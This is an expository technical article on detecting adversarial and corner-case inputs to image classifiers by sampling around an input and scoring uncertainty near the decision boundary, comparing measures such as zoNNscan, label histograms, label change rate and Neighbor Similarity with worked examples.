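# Uncertainty near a classifier's decision boundary as a way to detect adversarial and corner-case inputs

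## Decision boundaries, adversarial inputs and corner cases

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as the ten digits, or deer and horse. Most are neural networks, which engineers fit to labelled examples instead of writing rules by hand. They make few mistakes on pictures that resemble their training data, but they go wrong easily on pictures altered to fool them, and more often than usual on unaltered pictures that are odd or hard to classify. A car or a clinic that relies on a classifier would benefit from a warning when such an input arrives. One family of proposed methods takes a geometric approach, running the classifier on many slightly changed copies of the picture and checking how consistent its answers are.

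### Classes, regions and boundaries

For a classifier, a picture is a list of numbers. Each pixel of a greyscale picture contributes one number between 0 and 1, and each pixel of a colour picture contributes three. A list of $n$ numbers is a point in $n$-dimensional space, and the classifier is a function on that space. Its last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and an operation called softmax turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$ into probabilities:

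$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{c=1}^{C} e^{z_c}}$$

Softmax converts logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The predicted class is the one with the largest probability, and that probability is usually called the confidence. Softmax doesn't ensure that a classifier is right nine times in ten when its confidence is 0.9.

A classifier assigns a class to every point in the input space, dividing the space into regions, one per class. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) defines the decision boundary as the place where regions with different labels meet. At a point on the boundary, the two highest-scoring classes tie, but the other classes can score much lower. In a digit classifier, a point where "3" and "8" each get a probability of 0.5 and the other digits get 0 is on the boundary, and so is a point where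 all ten digits get 0.1.

A classifier with two-dimensional inputs divides the plane into class regions, like countries on a map, and the decision boundary is the border between them. The distance from an input to the nearest point on the boundary is the size of the smallest change that alters the predicted class. Real input spaces have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so researchers can draw only slices of them. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe drawing a slice by taking an input $x$ and two perpendicular directions $u_1$ and $u_2$, then colouring each point $x + \alpha_1 u_1 + \alpha_2 u_2$ by its predicted class. The picture depends heavily on the directions chosen. The boundary can look nearly straight and close to $x$ in one slice and sharply curved in another, and it usually looks far away in a slice along two random directions. A single slice can therefore make the nearest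 boundary seem much farther away than it is.

### Datasets and distances

This literature often uses three public collections of pictures. MNIST holds 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing, each a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 holds colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers, in ten classes such as airplane and truck. ImageNet is far larger. In its usual form it holds photographs in 1,000 classes, and Inception v3, a common ImageNet network, takes inputs of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 numbers. A typical standard input is an unaltered picture from one of the test sets.

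To speak of inputs "near" a boundary one needs a distance. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the usual choices, of which two matter most here:

$$\|x-x'\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)^2}, \qquad \|x-x'\|_\infty=\max_i |x_i-x'_i|$$

The L2 distance between two inputs is the straight-line distance, and the L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single input value. Turning one MNIST pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1 on both measures. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an L-infinity distance of 0.1 but an L2 distance of 2.8, and the same shift on an Inception-sized photograph gives an L2 distance of about 52. A distance is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the norm and the dataset. The neighbourhood of radius $r$ around an input contains all inputs within distance $r$ of it, and is a ball under L2 and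 a cube with sides of length $2r$ under L-infinity.

Neither distance matches human perception exactly, as Carlini and Wagner acknowledge. People can still read an MNIST digit after changes that would ruin a photograph, because its pixels are close to either "ink" or "no ink". Researchers therefore allow L-infinity changes of 0.2 or 0.25 on MNIST, whereas a common limit for colour pictures is 8/255, about 0.03.

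### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one to which someone has deliberately made a small change so that the classifier gets it wrong. Christian Szegedy and colleagues first noticed such inputs for image classifiers. The changes can be very small. Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3 misclassify ImageNet pictures by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. A decade of defences has not removed the weakness, and Scionis, Melis and colleagues still take it as their starting point in *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026).

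*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposes an explanation of adversarial examples based on the number of input dimensions. Suppose a score is roughly a weighted sum of the $n$ pixel values, with weights of average size $m$. An attacker who changes every pixel by $\varepsilon$, each in the direction that helps the attack, shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$. On MNIST, with $n = 784$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the shift is about $78m$, though no pixel changes by more than a tenth of its range. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out.

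An attack is an algorithm that looks for adversarial inputs, and it has to trade off two aims. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, describe the tension: an emphatic mistake takes a larger change, and a smaller change leaves the mistake less emphatic. A fixed-budget attack settles the size of the change in advance and does as much damage as it can within it. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that alters the label. With $\delta$ for the change, $y$ for the correct class, $f$ for the predicted class and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the probability of the correct class falls, the two problems are

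$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\| \ \text{ such that } f(x+\delta)\neq y .$$

The attacks that come up most often are these:

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, is a fixed-budget attack that moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in a single step, in whichever direction raises the loss.
- PGD, projected gradient descent, is FGSM in many small steps, with a return to the permitted neighbourhood whenever a step leaves it; Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued for it as the strongest attack that uses only gradients.
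- The Carlini-Wagner attack is a minimum-norm attack that minimises the size of the change plus a penalty for failing to reach the wrong class.

A minimum-norm attack stops once it crosses the decision boundary, so its output lies just past it, where two classes nearly tie. FGSM and PGD use the whole perturbation budget, even if they cross the boundary sooner. With a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues found that one network misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Such high confidence doesn't show that the images are far from the boundary, since probabilities can rise steeply just past it, but it does mean that the top two classes are usually far from tied.

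The name of an attack doesn't fully determine how close its adversarial inputs lie to the decision boundary. The Carlini-Wagner attack has a setting, $\kappa$, for how far the wrong class's logit must exceed the next-highest logit. At $\kappa = 0$, the search can stop at a tie. At $\kappa = 5$, the wrong class must be at least $e^5$, or about 148, times as probable as any other, so the attack has to move the input further. Readers therefore need to know $\kappa$ to interpret a study that reports detecting "Carlini-Wagner inputs."

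A detector based on closeness to the decision boundary also needs adversarial images to be closer to it than the originals, which has to be measured. If a correctly classified image and its adversarial version are a distance $d$ apart, the straight line between them must cross the boundary, so their distances to the boundary add up to at most $d$. Both images are therefore close to the boundary when $d$ is small. After a minimum-norm attack, the adversarial image is almost on the boundary and the original is nearly $d$ away from it. An attack with a large fixed budget can leave the adversarial image further from the boundary than the original.

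Results at a single perturbation budget are also hard to generalise. When Scionis and colleagues varied the budget from its usual value on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places in the L2 ranking. A detector that works at one budget may likewise fail at another, because the budget limits how far past the boundary an attack can go.

### What counts as a corner case

Corner cases are untampered inputs that a classifier is prone to get wrong. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of practical safety methods, notes that definitions otherwise vary and defines a corner case as any input that leads to unexpected or incorrect behaviour. This definition is too broad to imply anything about where corner cases lie relative to a decision boundary. Narrower definitions are based on disagreement between models, ambiguity or rarity.

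*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) uses disagreement between networks to find errors without manually labelled images. If one driving network steers left and others steer right on the same frame, at least one of them is probably wrong. In its best-known example, a network correctly steers left on one road image but turns right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version. DeepXplore creates its test inputs by modifying existing ones. *zoNNscan* (Jaouen and Le Merrer, 2018) applies the same criterion to unmodified images, defining corner cases as MNIST images on which three networks disagree.

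There is a reasonable argument that inputs on which two networks disagree lie near their decision boundaries. Such an input lies between the two boundaries, in a region that the networks assign to different classes. If both networks are accurate, their boundaries should nearly coincide, which would make this region narrow and place everything in it close to both boundaries. The argument fails where the boundaries differ widely, as they may in parts of the input space with little training data.

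Ambiguity is a property of the picture and the task. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, call an input truly ambiguous if more than one class has a non-zero probability of being its correct label, as with a scrawl that could be a 4 or a 9. They expect such inputs to lie close to the boundary of a well-trained classifier, but warn that an input on some network's boundary may be clear to a person. For example, of the 300 MNIST test pictures on which a standard network was most uncertain, they could identify only 18 as possibly ambiguous, and only a few of those clearly were. Many of the rest were malformed, or were plain digits that the network was unsure how to classify.

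For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected 511,400 human judgements on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, about 50 for each. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) derives a human uncertainty score from these judgements and finds that more than 80% of the pictures score below 0.1. Ambiguity is therefore uncommon in the standard test sets, but the pictures that networks misclassify tend to score higher.

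Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, define a corner case as an input with a probability near zero under the training data. Examples are an unfamiliar animal on the road, or fog for a network trained only on clear weather. Fog stops being a corner case once foggy images are added to the training set. A corner case by this definition can lie anywhere relative to the decision boundary, including deep inside one class's region. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that ReLU networks, a very common type, are almost always highly confident far from their training data. Their result doesn't show where a foggy street falls, since it may not be far from the training data in their sense, but unfamiliarity alone is no reason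 to expect an input to lie near a boundary.

*Corner Case Data Description and Detection* (Ouyang, Sanz Marco et al., 2021) defines a corner case as an input that a classifier can mislabel after a small perturbation. Inputs close to a decision boundary qualify automatically, so finding that corner cases lie near boundaries would only restate the definition.

### The hypothesis and how to score a detector

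The central hypothesis, as Jaouen and Le Merrer state it, is that adversarial inputs and corner cases lie close to decision boundaries, so the classifier's measured uncertainty should be higher around them than around standard inputs. Their zoNNscan index averages the uncertainty over random points in a small cube around the input. Any score of this kind, whether it records uncertainty or counts the other classes that appear nearby, is a measure of *boundary uncertainty*. The hypothesis holds only if adversarial inputs and corner cases are closer to a boundary than standard inputs are, and if the score can detect the difference from a practical number of samples.

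To turn a score into a detector, one sets a threshold and flags every input that scores above it. Suppose four troublesome inputs score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, and five standard ones score 0.65, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05. A threshold of 0.5 catches three of the four troublesome inputs, a detection rate of 75%, and wrongly flags one of the five standard ones, a false-alarm rate of 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.15 catches all four troublesome inputs but raises the false-alarm rate to 60%.

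AUROC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-alarm rate, summarizes performance across all thresholds. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) interprets it as the probability that a random troublesome input scores higher than a random standard one. In the example, the troublesome input scores higher in 16 of the 20 such pairs, so the AUROC is 0.8, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

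An AUROC of 0.8 can make a detector seem more useful than it is. If one input in a thousand is troublesome, the detector with the 0.5 threshold will raise about 200 false alarms per thousand inputs and, on average, less than one true alarm. In practice, the false-alarm rate has to be very low before anyone can act on the alarms, and the AUROC doesn't show how many troublesome inputs a detector still catches at such a low rate.

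## How uncertainty around an input is measured

Every measure of boundary uncertainty starts by running the classifier on modified copies of an input. Some measures use all the class probabilities from each run, while others use only the predicted class. They also differ in how they combine the results into one number.

An older method, test-time augmentation, also uses changed copies, but averages their outputs to get a better prediction. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) contrasts this with consistency scores, which treat agreement among the outputs as a sign that the original prediction is reliable. Feature squeezing, a simple detector based on consistency, smooths a picture or stores it with fewer bits per pixel, and flags the picture if the prediction changes. The measures below use random changes instead, and usually many more copies.

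Here, $x$ is the input and $x_1,\dots,x_k$ are its copies. For copy $i$, the classifier gives a list $p(x_i)$ of $C$ class probabilities and predicts the class $f(x_i)$.

### zoNNscan

The zoNNscan index of Jaouen and Le Merrer rests on Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. They take the logarithm to base $C$, so that the entropy runs from 0 to 1 whatever the number of classes:

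$$H(p) = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c \log_C p_c, \qquad \text{with } 0\log_C 0 = 0$$

This normalised entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 when every class has the same share. If $m$ classes split all the probability equally, it is $\log_C m$. With ten classes, as in MNIST, a two-way tie scores 0.301 and a three-way tie 0.477. With 1,000 classes, as in ImageNet, a two-way tie scores only 0.100. So a point on the decision boundary can have quite a low normalised entropy, and the same value means different things on the two datasets.

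zoNNscan is the average of this entropy over the neighbourhood of $x$. For a point $U$ drawn uniformly from the neighbourhood,

$$\text{zoNNscan}(x,r) = \mathbb{E}\big[H(p(U))\big], \qquad U \in \{u\in[0,1]^n : \|u-x\|_\infty \le r\}$$

The neighbourhood is the L-infinity cube around $x$, clipped so that every pixel stays between 0 and 1. Nobody can compute the average exactly for a neural network with hundreds of inputs, so Jaouen and Le Merrer estimate it by random sampling:

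1. For each pixel value $x_j$, draw a number uniformly between $\max(0, x_j-r)$ and $\min(1, x_j+r)$. Together these numbers make one copy of the picture.
2. Run the classifier on the copy and compute the normalised entropy of its output.
3. Repeat until there are $k$ entropies, and return their mean.

The clipping shifts the average brightness of the copies when a picture has a lot of pure black or white. With $r=0.025$, a mid-grey pixel of 0.5 varies between 0.475 and 0.525, but a black pixel can only get lighter, by 0.0125 on average. An MNIST digit is mostly black background, so its copies all have a slightly grey background, and the original image is near a corner of its neighbourhood rather than at the centre.

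Increasing the number of samples $k$ brings the estimate closer to the true average entropy over the cube, but doesn't make that average more informative about the boundary. Entropies between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the standard error of their mean is at most $0.5/\sqrt{k}$, regardless of the number of pixels. This bound is 0.05 for 100 samples and 0.005 for the 10,000 that Jaouen and Le Merrer normally use.

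The radius $r$ matters much more, because it determines what the index measures. At $r=0$ every copy is identical to $x$, and zoNNscan is the entropy of the classifier's ordinary output. In one of Jaouen and Le Merrer's examples, a handwritten 6 that the network recognises with a confidence of about 0.9 scores about 0.2 at this radius. At $r=1$ the clipped cube covers the entire input space, so the index is the same for every input and describes only the classifier. Useful radii lie between these extremes, and Jaouen and Le Merrer suggest computing the index at a series of growing radii and looking for sharp changes. They give no rule for choosing a single radius, which a detector with one threshold needs.

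### The label histogram

A more direct way to find out which classes are present in a neighbourhood is to ignore the probabilities and record the predicted classes. Cao and Gong (2017), in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, draw samples from the same clipped cube and count how many fall in each class region. Divided by $k$, the counts form a label histogram:

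$$h_c = \frac{1}{k}\,\big|\{i : f(x_i)=c\}\big|$$

Each $h_c$ estimates the share of the cube's volume that belongs to class $c$. Cao and Gong use the histogram to replace the classifier's prediction with a majority vote, but it can also be used for detection, with its normalised entropy $H(h)$ as the score. The entropy is 0 if all samples get the same label and 1 if the labels divide evenly among all the classes.

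Cao and Gong choose $r$ by starting with a small radius and increasing it in steps for as long as the majority vote is at least as accurate on ordinary validation images as the classifier alone. They keep the last radius that passes because, they argue, a larger cube forces an attacker to push an input further past the boundary. The rule's main advantage is that it needs no adversarial inputs, since a defender may not know what an attacker will use. However, it tunes $r$ for the vote, and a cube can contain a fair number of points with other labels without changing the majority. The radius it selects therefore may not be the one at which $H(h)$ best separates adversarial inputs from standard ones.

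### Label change rate

An even simpler summary of the labels is the share that differ from the label of $x$ itself. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples for Deep Neural Networks through Mutation Testing*, define it as

$$\kappa(x) = \frac{1}{k}\,\big|\{i : f(x_i)\neq f(x)\}\big|$$

Their copies don't have to come from a cube, but they want the changes to be realistic and to leave the content of the picture alone, such as different lighting or a small rectangle blocking part of the camera's view. They control the amount of change with a step size. They also use "adversarial" more broadly than most authors, for any input the classifier gets wrong, including ordinary test pictures. The name "label change rate" comes from a follow-up, *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2018), which computes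 the same fraction over slightly altered versions of the network while keeping the input fixed.

Computing $\kappa$ from a fixed number of samples is wasteful when the answer is obvious early on. In their work on changed inputs, Wang and colleagues therefore use the sequential probability ratio test, a statistical procedure that draws samples one at a time and stops once the evidence is strong enough. They estimate a typical label change rate for correctly classified inputs, multiply it by a chosen factor to get a threshold $t$, and set two rates on either side of it, $p_0 = t-\sigma$ and $p_1 = t+\sigma$. After $n$ samples with $c$ label changes, the test compares how well the two rates explain the data:

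$$\left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{c}\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n-c}$$

If this ratio reaches $(1-\beta)/\alpha$, the test concludes that $\kappa(x)$ is above the threshold and flags the input. If it drops to $\beta/(1-\alpha)$, the test concludes the opposite. Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the error probabilities the user is willing to accept.

Suppose the threshold is 0.06, $\sigma$ is 0.02, and both error probabilities are 0.05. The two rates are then 0.04 and 0.08, and the test stops when the ratio reaches 19 or 1/19. Each label change doubles the ratio, and each unchanged label multiplies it by about 0.958. If the test updates the ratio after every sample, it can flag an input after five label changes in a row or clear it after 70 samples without a change, both far fewer than 10,000 samples.

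Wang and colleagues describe the result as a detection with a bounded error, but the bound limits only the chance of misjudging whether $\kappa(x)$ lies above the threshold, and only when $\kappa(x)$ is outside the gap between $p_0$ and $p_1$. It doesn't limit the chance that an input with a high label change rate is ordinary. If a tenth of standard inputs have rates well above the threshold, the test will flag nearly all of them, and the bound won't count those flags as errors because the rates really are above the threshold.

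The step size has the same role as $r$ in a cube. Wang and colleagues call a step size optimal if it maximizes the difference between the average rates for correctly classified and adversarial inputs. Unlike Cao and Gong's rule, this criterion is designed for detection, but applying it requires adversarial inputs.

### Boundary Status and Neighbor Similarity

Two further measures come from *Structure of Classifier Boundaries* (Karr, Bowen and colleagues, 2026), which studies classifiers that assign a short piece of DNA to one of three virus genomes. Each piece is a string of 101 letters, and each letter can take five values (the four bases and N for "unreadable"). Two strings are neighbours if they differ in exactly one letter, so every string has $101 \times 4 = 404$ neighbours. This is few enough to run the classifier on all of them instead of a random sample.

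Because this input space is discrete, Karr and colleagues define the "boundary" as the set of inputs that have at least one neighbour with a different label. An input can be on this boundary without two labels being equally probable. Neither of their measures uses probabilities, and they intend both for classifiers that don't produce trustworthy confidence scores.

Boundary Status is the number of competing classes among the neighbours. Karr and Ruane (2026), in *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance*, write it for any number of classes. With $N(x)$ for the set of neighbours,

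$$\mathrm{BS}(x) = \big|\{\,c \neq f(x) : f(x')=c \text{ for some } x'\in N(x)\,\}\big|$$

It is 0 when all the neighbours have the same label as $x$, and $C-1$ when every other class appears at least once. A class counts the same whether one neighbour or 300 belong to it.

Neighbor Similarity takes the frequencies into account. It uses the Hellinger distance, which compares two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ and runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they have no class in common:

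$$D(p,q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{c}\left(\sqrt{p_c}-\sqrt{q_c}\right)^2}, \qquad \mathrm{NS}(x) = 1 - D(q_x,\,q_{N(x)})$$

The distribution $q_x$ puts all its weight on the predicted class of $x$, and $q_{N(x)}$ is the label histogram of the neighbours. A Neighbor Similarity of 1 means that every neighbour has the label of $x$, and 0 means that none does. High values therefore indicate certainty, whereas high values of all the other measures indicate uncertainty.

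Karr and colleagues remark that Neighbor Similarity depends only on how many neighbours differ and not on which classes they have. A short calculation shows why. Let $s$ be the share of neighbours with the same label as $x$. The predicted class contributes $(1-\sqrt{s})^2$ to the sum, and all the other classes together contribute $1-s$, however they divide it up. The total is $2-2\sqrt{s}$, and so

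$$\mathrm{NS}(x) = 1-\sqrt{1-\sqrt{s}} = 1-\sqrt{1-\sqrt{1-\kappa(x)}}$$

Neighbor Similarity is therefore the label change rate on a different scale. When both are computed on the same neighbours, a higher label change rate always means a lower Neighbor Similarity, so the two have the same AUROC as detectors. The Hellinger scale spreads out the low rates. If one neighbour in 404 has a different label, the label change rate rises from 0 to only 0.0025, but Neighbor Similarity falls from 1 to 0.965.

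For pictures, it makes more sense to compute these measures from random samples in a neighbourhood of radius $r$ than from every picture that differs by one brightness level in one pixel value. A CIFAR-10 picture has up to 6,144 such neighbours, which would require many classifier runs, and hardly any of these small changes would alter a label.

There is some evidence that Neighbor Similarity can be estimated from a small sample of neighbours. Karr and colleagues predicted its full value from random subsets of the 404 neighbours. The relative error was about 5% with 20 neighbours and improved very little beyond 80. However, they fitted and tested the predictions on the same 5,869 strings, and they say it isn't clear how the number of neighbours needed would grow for larger problems. Boundary Status is harder to estimate from a sample. If only one of the 404 neighbours belongs to a third class,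 a random subset of 20 has about a 5% chance of including it. The sampled count is a lower bound because sampling can miss competing classes but can't add any.

Karr and Ruane warn of a problem that affects every measure here. In some parts of the input space, a classifier gives every input the same label, so Neighbor Similarity is high even though the prediction may be wrong.

### The mean of the entropies and the entropy of the mean

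zoNNscan computes an entropy for each sample and then takes the mean. One can also do the two steps in the opposite order: average the outputs class by class, and then compute a single entropy from the average. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) does this with six copies of a picture (the original, two mirror images and three rotations) for a network that assigns a class to each pixel. With $\bar p$ for the average output, the two quantities are

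$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(p(x_i)) \qquad\text{and}\qquad H(\bar p), \quad \bar p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p(x_i)$$

zoNNscan and the entropy of the average output look similar but can differ greatly. Suppose the classifier is completely sure about every sample but assigns the samples to different classes. Each output then has an entropy of 0, so zoNNscan is also 0. But the average output spreads its probability over several classes, so its entropy is well above 0.

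The difference between the two quantities has a meaning of its own. Imagine picking one of the $k$ samples at random, and then drawing a label according to the probabilities that the classifier gives for that sample. The entropy of the mean measures the uncertainty about the label for someone who doesn't know which sample it came from. The mean entropy measures the uncertainty that remains, on average, once that person finds out. The difference is the information that the choice of sample carries about the label, which is known as the mutual information between perturbation and label:

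$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(p(x_i)) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c(x_i)\,\log_C\frac{p_c(x_i)}{\bar p_c}$$

The right-hand side averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far each output lies from the mean output. This divergence is never negative, so the entropy of the mean is never smaller than the mean entropy. The two are equal only when the classifier gives the same output for every sample.

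Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, use the same subtraction to look for adversarial inputs, but they vary the network at random and keep the image fixed. They point out that a digit halfway between a 1 and a 7 has high entropy but low mutual information, because every version of the network gives similarly uncertain predictions for it. They prefer mutual information for this reason, since flagging a digit that is ambiguous but not adversarial would be a false alarm. The same property makes mutual information unsuitable for finding ambiguous corner cases, because it will be low for exactly those inputs.

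When researchers vary the network, they usually call the mean entropy "aleatoric" uncertainty, meaning noise in the data, and the mutual information "epistemic" uncertainty, meaning the model's lack of knowledge. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, stress that this split is a modelling convention, and that the same variation can count as either type depending on the model and the features. The names fit even less well when the input varies and the network stays fixed, so it seems safer to read the mutual information as disagreement among the outputs in a neighbourhood.

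One standard objection to mutual information doesn't apply when it is read as a measure of disagreement. Wimmer and co-authors showed that mutual information isn't at its maximum under complete ignorance, and *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) gives this result as one reason for using a different measure. This is a real flaw in a measure of ignorance. But a measure of disagreement should peak when the classifier is sure of every sample and divides the samples evenly among all the classes, which is when mutual information reaches 1.

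### Three neighbourhoods compared

An example with ten classes shows how much depends on the choice of measure. Take three inputs whose neighbourhoods look like this:

- **A.** The classifier labels half the samples "4" and half "9", each with full confidence. The input itself gets a "4".
- **B.** The classifier gives every sample, and the input, a probability of 0.55 for one class and 0.45 for another.
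- **C.** The classifier is fully confident about every sample, but 70% of the samples go to one class and 10% to each of three others. The input belongs to the class with 70%.

In A and C every single output has an entropy of 0, so the mean entropy is 0 as well. The average output in A gives 0.5 to each of two classes, and its entropy is $\log_{10} 2 = 0.301$. In C it is

$$-0.7\log_{10}0.7 - 3\times 0.1\log_{10}0.1 = 0.108 + 0.300 = 0.408$$

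In B all the outputs are the same, so the mean entropy and the entropy of the mean coincide:

$$-0.55\log_{10}0.55 - 0.45\log_{10}0.45 = 0.143 + 0.156 = 0.299$$

For Neighbor Similarity, the share of samples with the input's own label is 0.5 in A, 1 in B and 0.7 in C.

| Measure | A: confident, 50/50 | B: undecided everywhere | C: confident, 70/10/10/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| zoNNscan (mean entropy) | 0 | 0.299 | 0 |
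| Entropy of the mean output | 0.301 | 0.299 | 0.408 |
| Mutual information | 0.301 | 0 | 0.408 |
| Entropy of the label histogram | 0.301 | 0 | 0.408 |
| Boundary Status (competing classes) | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Label change rate | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Neighbor Similarity (low = uncertain) | 0.46 | 1 | 0.60 |

Only B is uncertain according to zoNNscan. Boundary Status, the mutual information and the entropy of the histogram rank C as the most uncertain, followed by A, with B not uncertain at all. The label change rate and Neighbor Similarity rank A above C. The entropy of the mean gives the order C, A, B, but its values for A and B are nearly the same, even though the classifier contradicts itself with full confidence in A and never changes its answer in B. The entropy of the mean registers confident disagreement, which zoNNscan doesn't, but the mutual information is needed to distinguish that disagreement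 from shared indecision.

The input's own label also matters, but the entropies don't depend on it. Suppose the input in C belonged to one of the classes with 10%. The label change rate would rise from 0.3 to 0.9 and Neighbor Similarity would drop from 0.60 to 0.17, while every entropy in the table would stay the same. In the extreme case, the classifier labels the input "3" and every sample around it "0", with full confidence each time. Both entropies and the mutual information are then 0, while the label change rate is at its maximum of 1. Something close to this happens with adversarial inputs. When Cao and Gong sampled around nine adversarial versions of a handwritten 0, the classifier labeled most of the samples around most of them "0". A detector that relies on entropy alone could pass such an input as safe because the samples around it are labeled so uniformly.

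Neighbourhood A is an idealisation. A neural network's probabilities change continuously, so between a confident "4" and a confident "9" there must be a band where its prediction is uncertain, and samples in that band raise zoNNscan. But the band can be thin. If 2% of the samples fall in it, with an entropy of 0.3 each, and the rest have zero entropy, zoNNscan is 0.006, even though half the neighbourhood belongs to another class.

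The width of the band depends on how steeply the probabilities change, which can vary without the boundary moving. For example, multiplying all of a network's logits by ten leaves its predictions and boundaries unchanged. In B, however, it would change the probabilities from 0.55 and 0.45 to 0.88 and 0.12, and zoNNscan would fall from 0.299 to 0.158. The measures that use only labels wouldn't change. So a difference in zoNNscan between two networks may reflect only how confident each of them tends to be.

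Jaouen and Le Merrer introduced zoNNscan in 2018 as an index of boundary uncertainty "in terms of the presence of other classes", and kept that description in the version they published in 2021. The index doesn't count other classes. It can be 0 when three of them are present, as in C, and well above 0 when there are none, as in B. They reason correctly that some of the samples around an input near a boundary will fall into another class, but those samples raise the index only if the classifier is unsure about them. The classifier's uncertainty and the presence of other classes may well be correlated in real networks, in which case zoNNscan could still work as a detector, but that has to be tested by experiment. Jaouen and Le Merrer had the data to check this for several inputs, since they plot the average confidence of each class alongside the index, and the entropy of those averages is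 the entropy of the mean.

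## What random samples can and cannot find near an input

Every measure described so far uses random samples from the neighbourhood, so a competing class can affect the score only if samples land in or near it. On a map, a few hundred random points would soon reveal a nearby border, but in a space with hundreds of dimensions they usually won't, even when the border passes well inside the neighbourhood.

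### Random directions

Suppose that the decision boundary near an input $x$ is flat and lies at an L2 distance $D$. The shortest path to it follows a unit vector $w$ perpendicular to the boundary. A step of length $t$ along another unit vector $v$ moves only $t\,(w\cdot v)$ towards the boundary, so it reaches the boundary at $t = D/(w\cdot v)$. The squares of the $n$ components of $v$ add up to 1, so if $v$ is random, each component is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size, and so is its component along $w$. Half of all random directions lead away from the boundary. In the other half, the boundary is typically about $\sqrt{n}$ times as far away as its nearest point, or 28 times for MNIST, 55 times for CIFAR-10 and 518 times for an Inception-sized photograph.

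Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved this scaling for linear classifiers and for boundaries that curve only slightly. The factor $\sqrt{n}$ is a typical size, and the distance along a single random line can be much longer, because $w\cdot v$ may be close to 0. In their experiments, an attack chose the best direction within a random subspace of $m$ dimensions, for which the theory predicts a distance of $\sqrt{n/m}\,D$. On four networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the average distance over 1,000 images stayed within about 10% of the prediction, for $m$ down to a hundredth of $n$. These experiments don't cover single random directions, but they show that an attack searching a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions needs a change only about 10 times as long as the shortest one.

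### The chance that a sample crosses

zoNNscan and the label histogram take their samples from a cube. Write a sample as $x+u$, where each $u_i$ is uniform between $-r$ and $r$, and leave out the clipping for now. The sample crosses the boundary if $w\cdot u > D$. Each $u_i$ has mean 0 and variance $r^2/3$, and the squares of the weights $w_i$ add up to 1, so $w\cdot u$ also has mean 0 and variance $r^2/3$. It is a sum of many small independent terms, which makes it roughly normal unless a few pixels carry most of the weight. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution,

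$$P(\text{sample crosses}) \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt{3}\,D}{r}\right)$$

The number of pixels no longer appears in this formula, but it affects how far the cube extends. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) show in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* that the L-infinity distance to a flat boundary is $D/\sum_i|w_i|$. If the weights are roughly normally distributed, the sum is about $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$, or 22 for MNIST. A cube of radius $r$ then reaches flat boundaries up to $22r$ away, while the distance a random sample moves towards the boundary has a standard deviation of only $0.58r$.

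Their main theorem for linear classifiers gives the radius at which a given small share of random samples changes label. For cube noise, this radius is $\sum_i|w_i|$ times the L-infinity distance, up to constants that depend only on the share. With typical weights, the factor is again of order $\sqrt{n}$. But if the classifier uses only one pixel, the factor is 1, and samples start to cross the boundary almost as soon as the cube reaches it. For Gaussian noise, the factor is $\sqrt{n}$ when every pixel gets independent noise of the same size, and smaller when the noise is concentrated along $w$.

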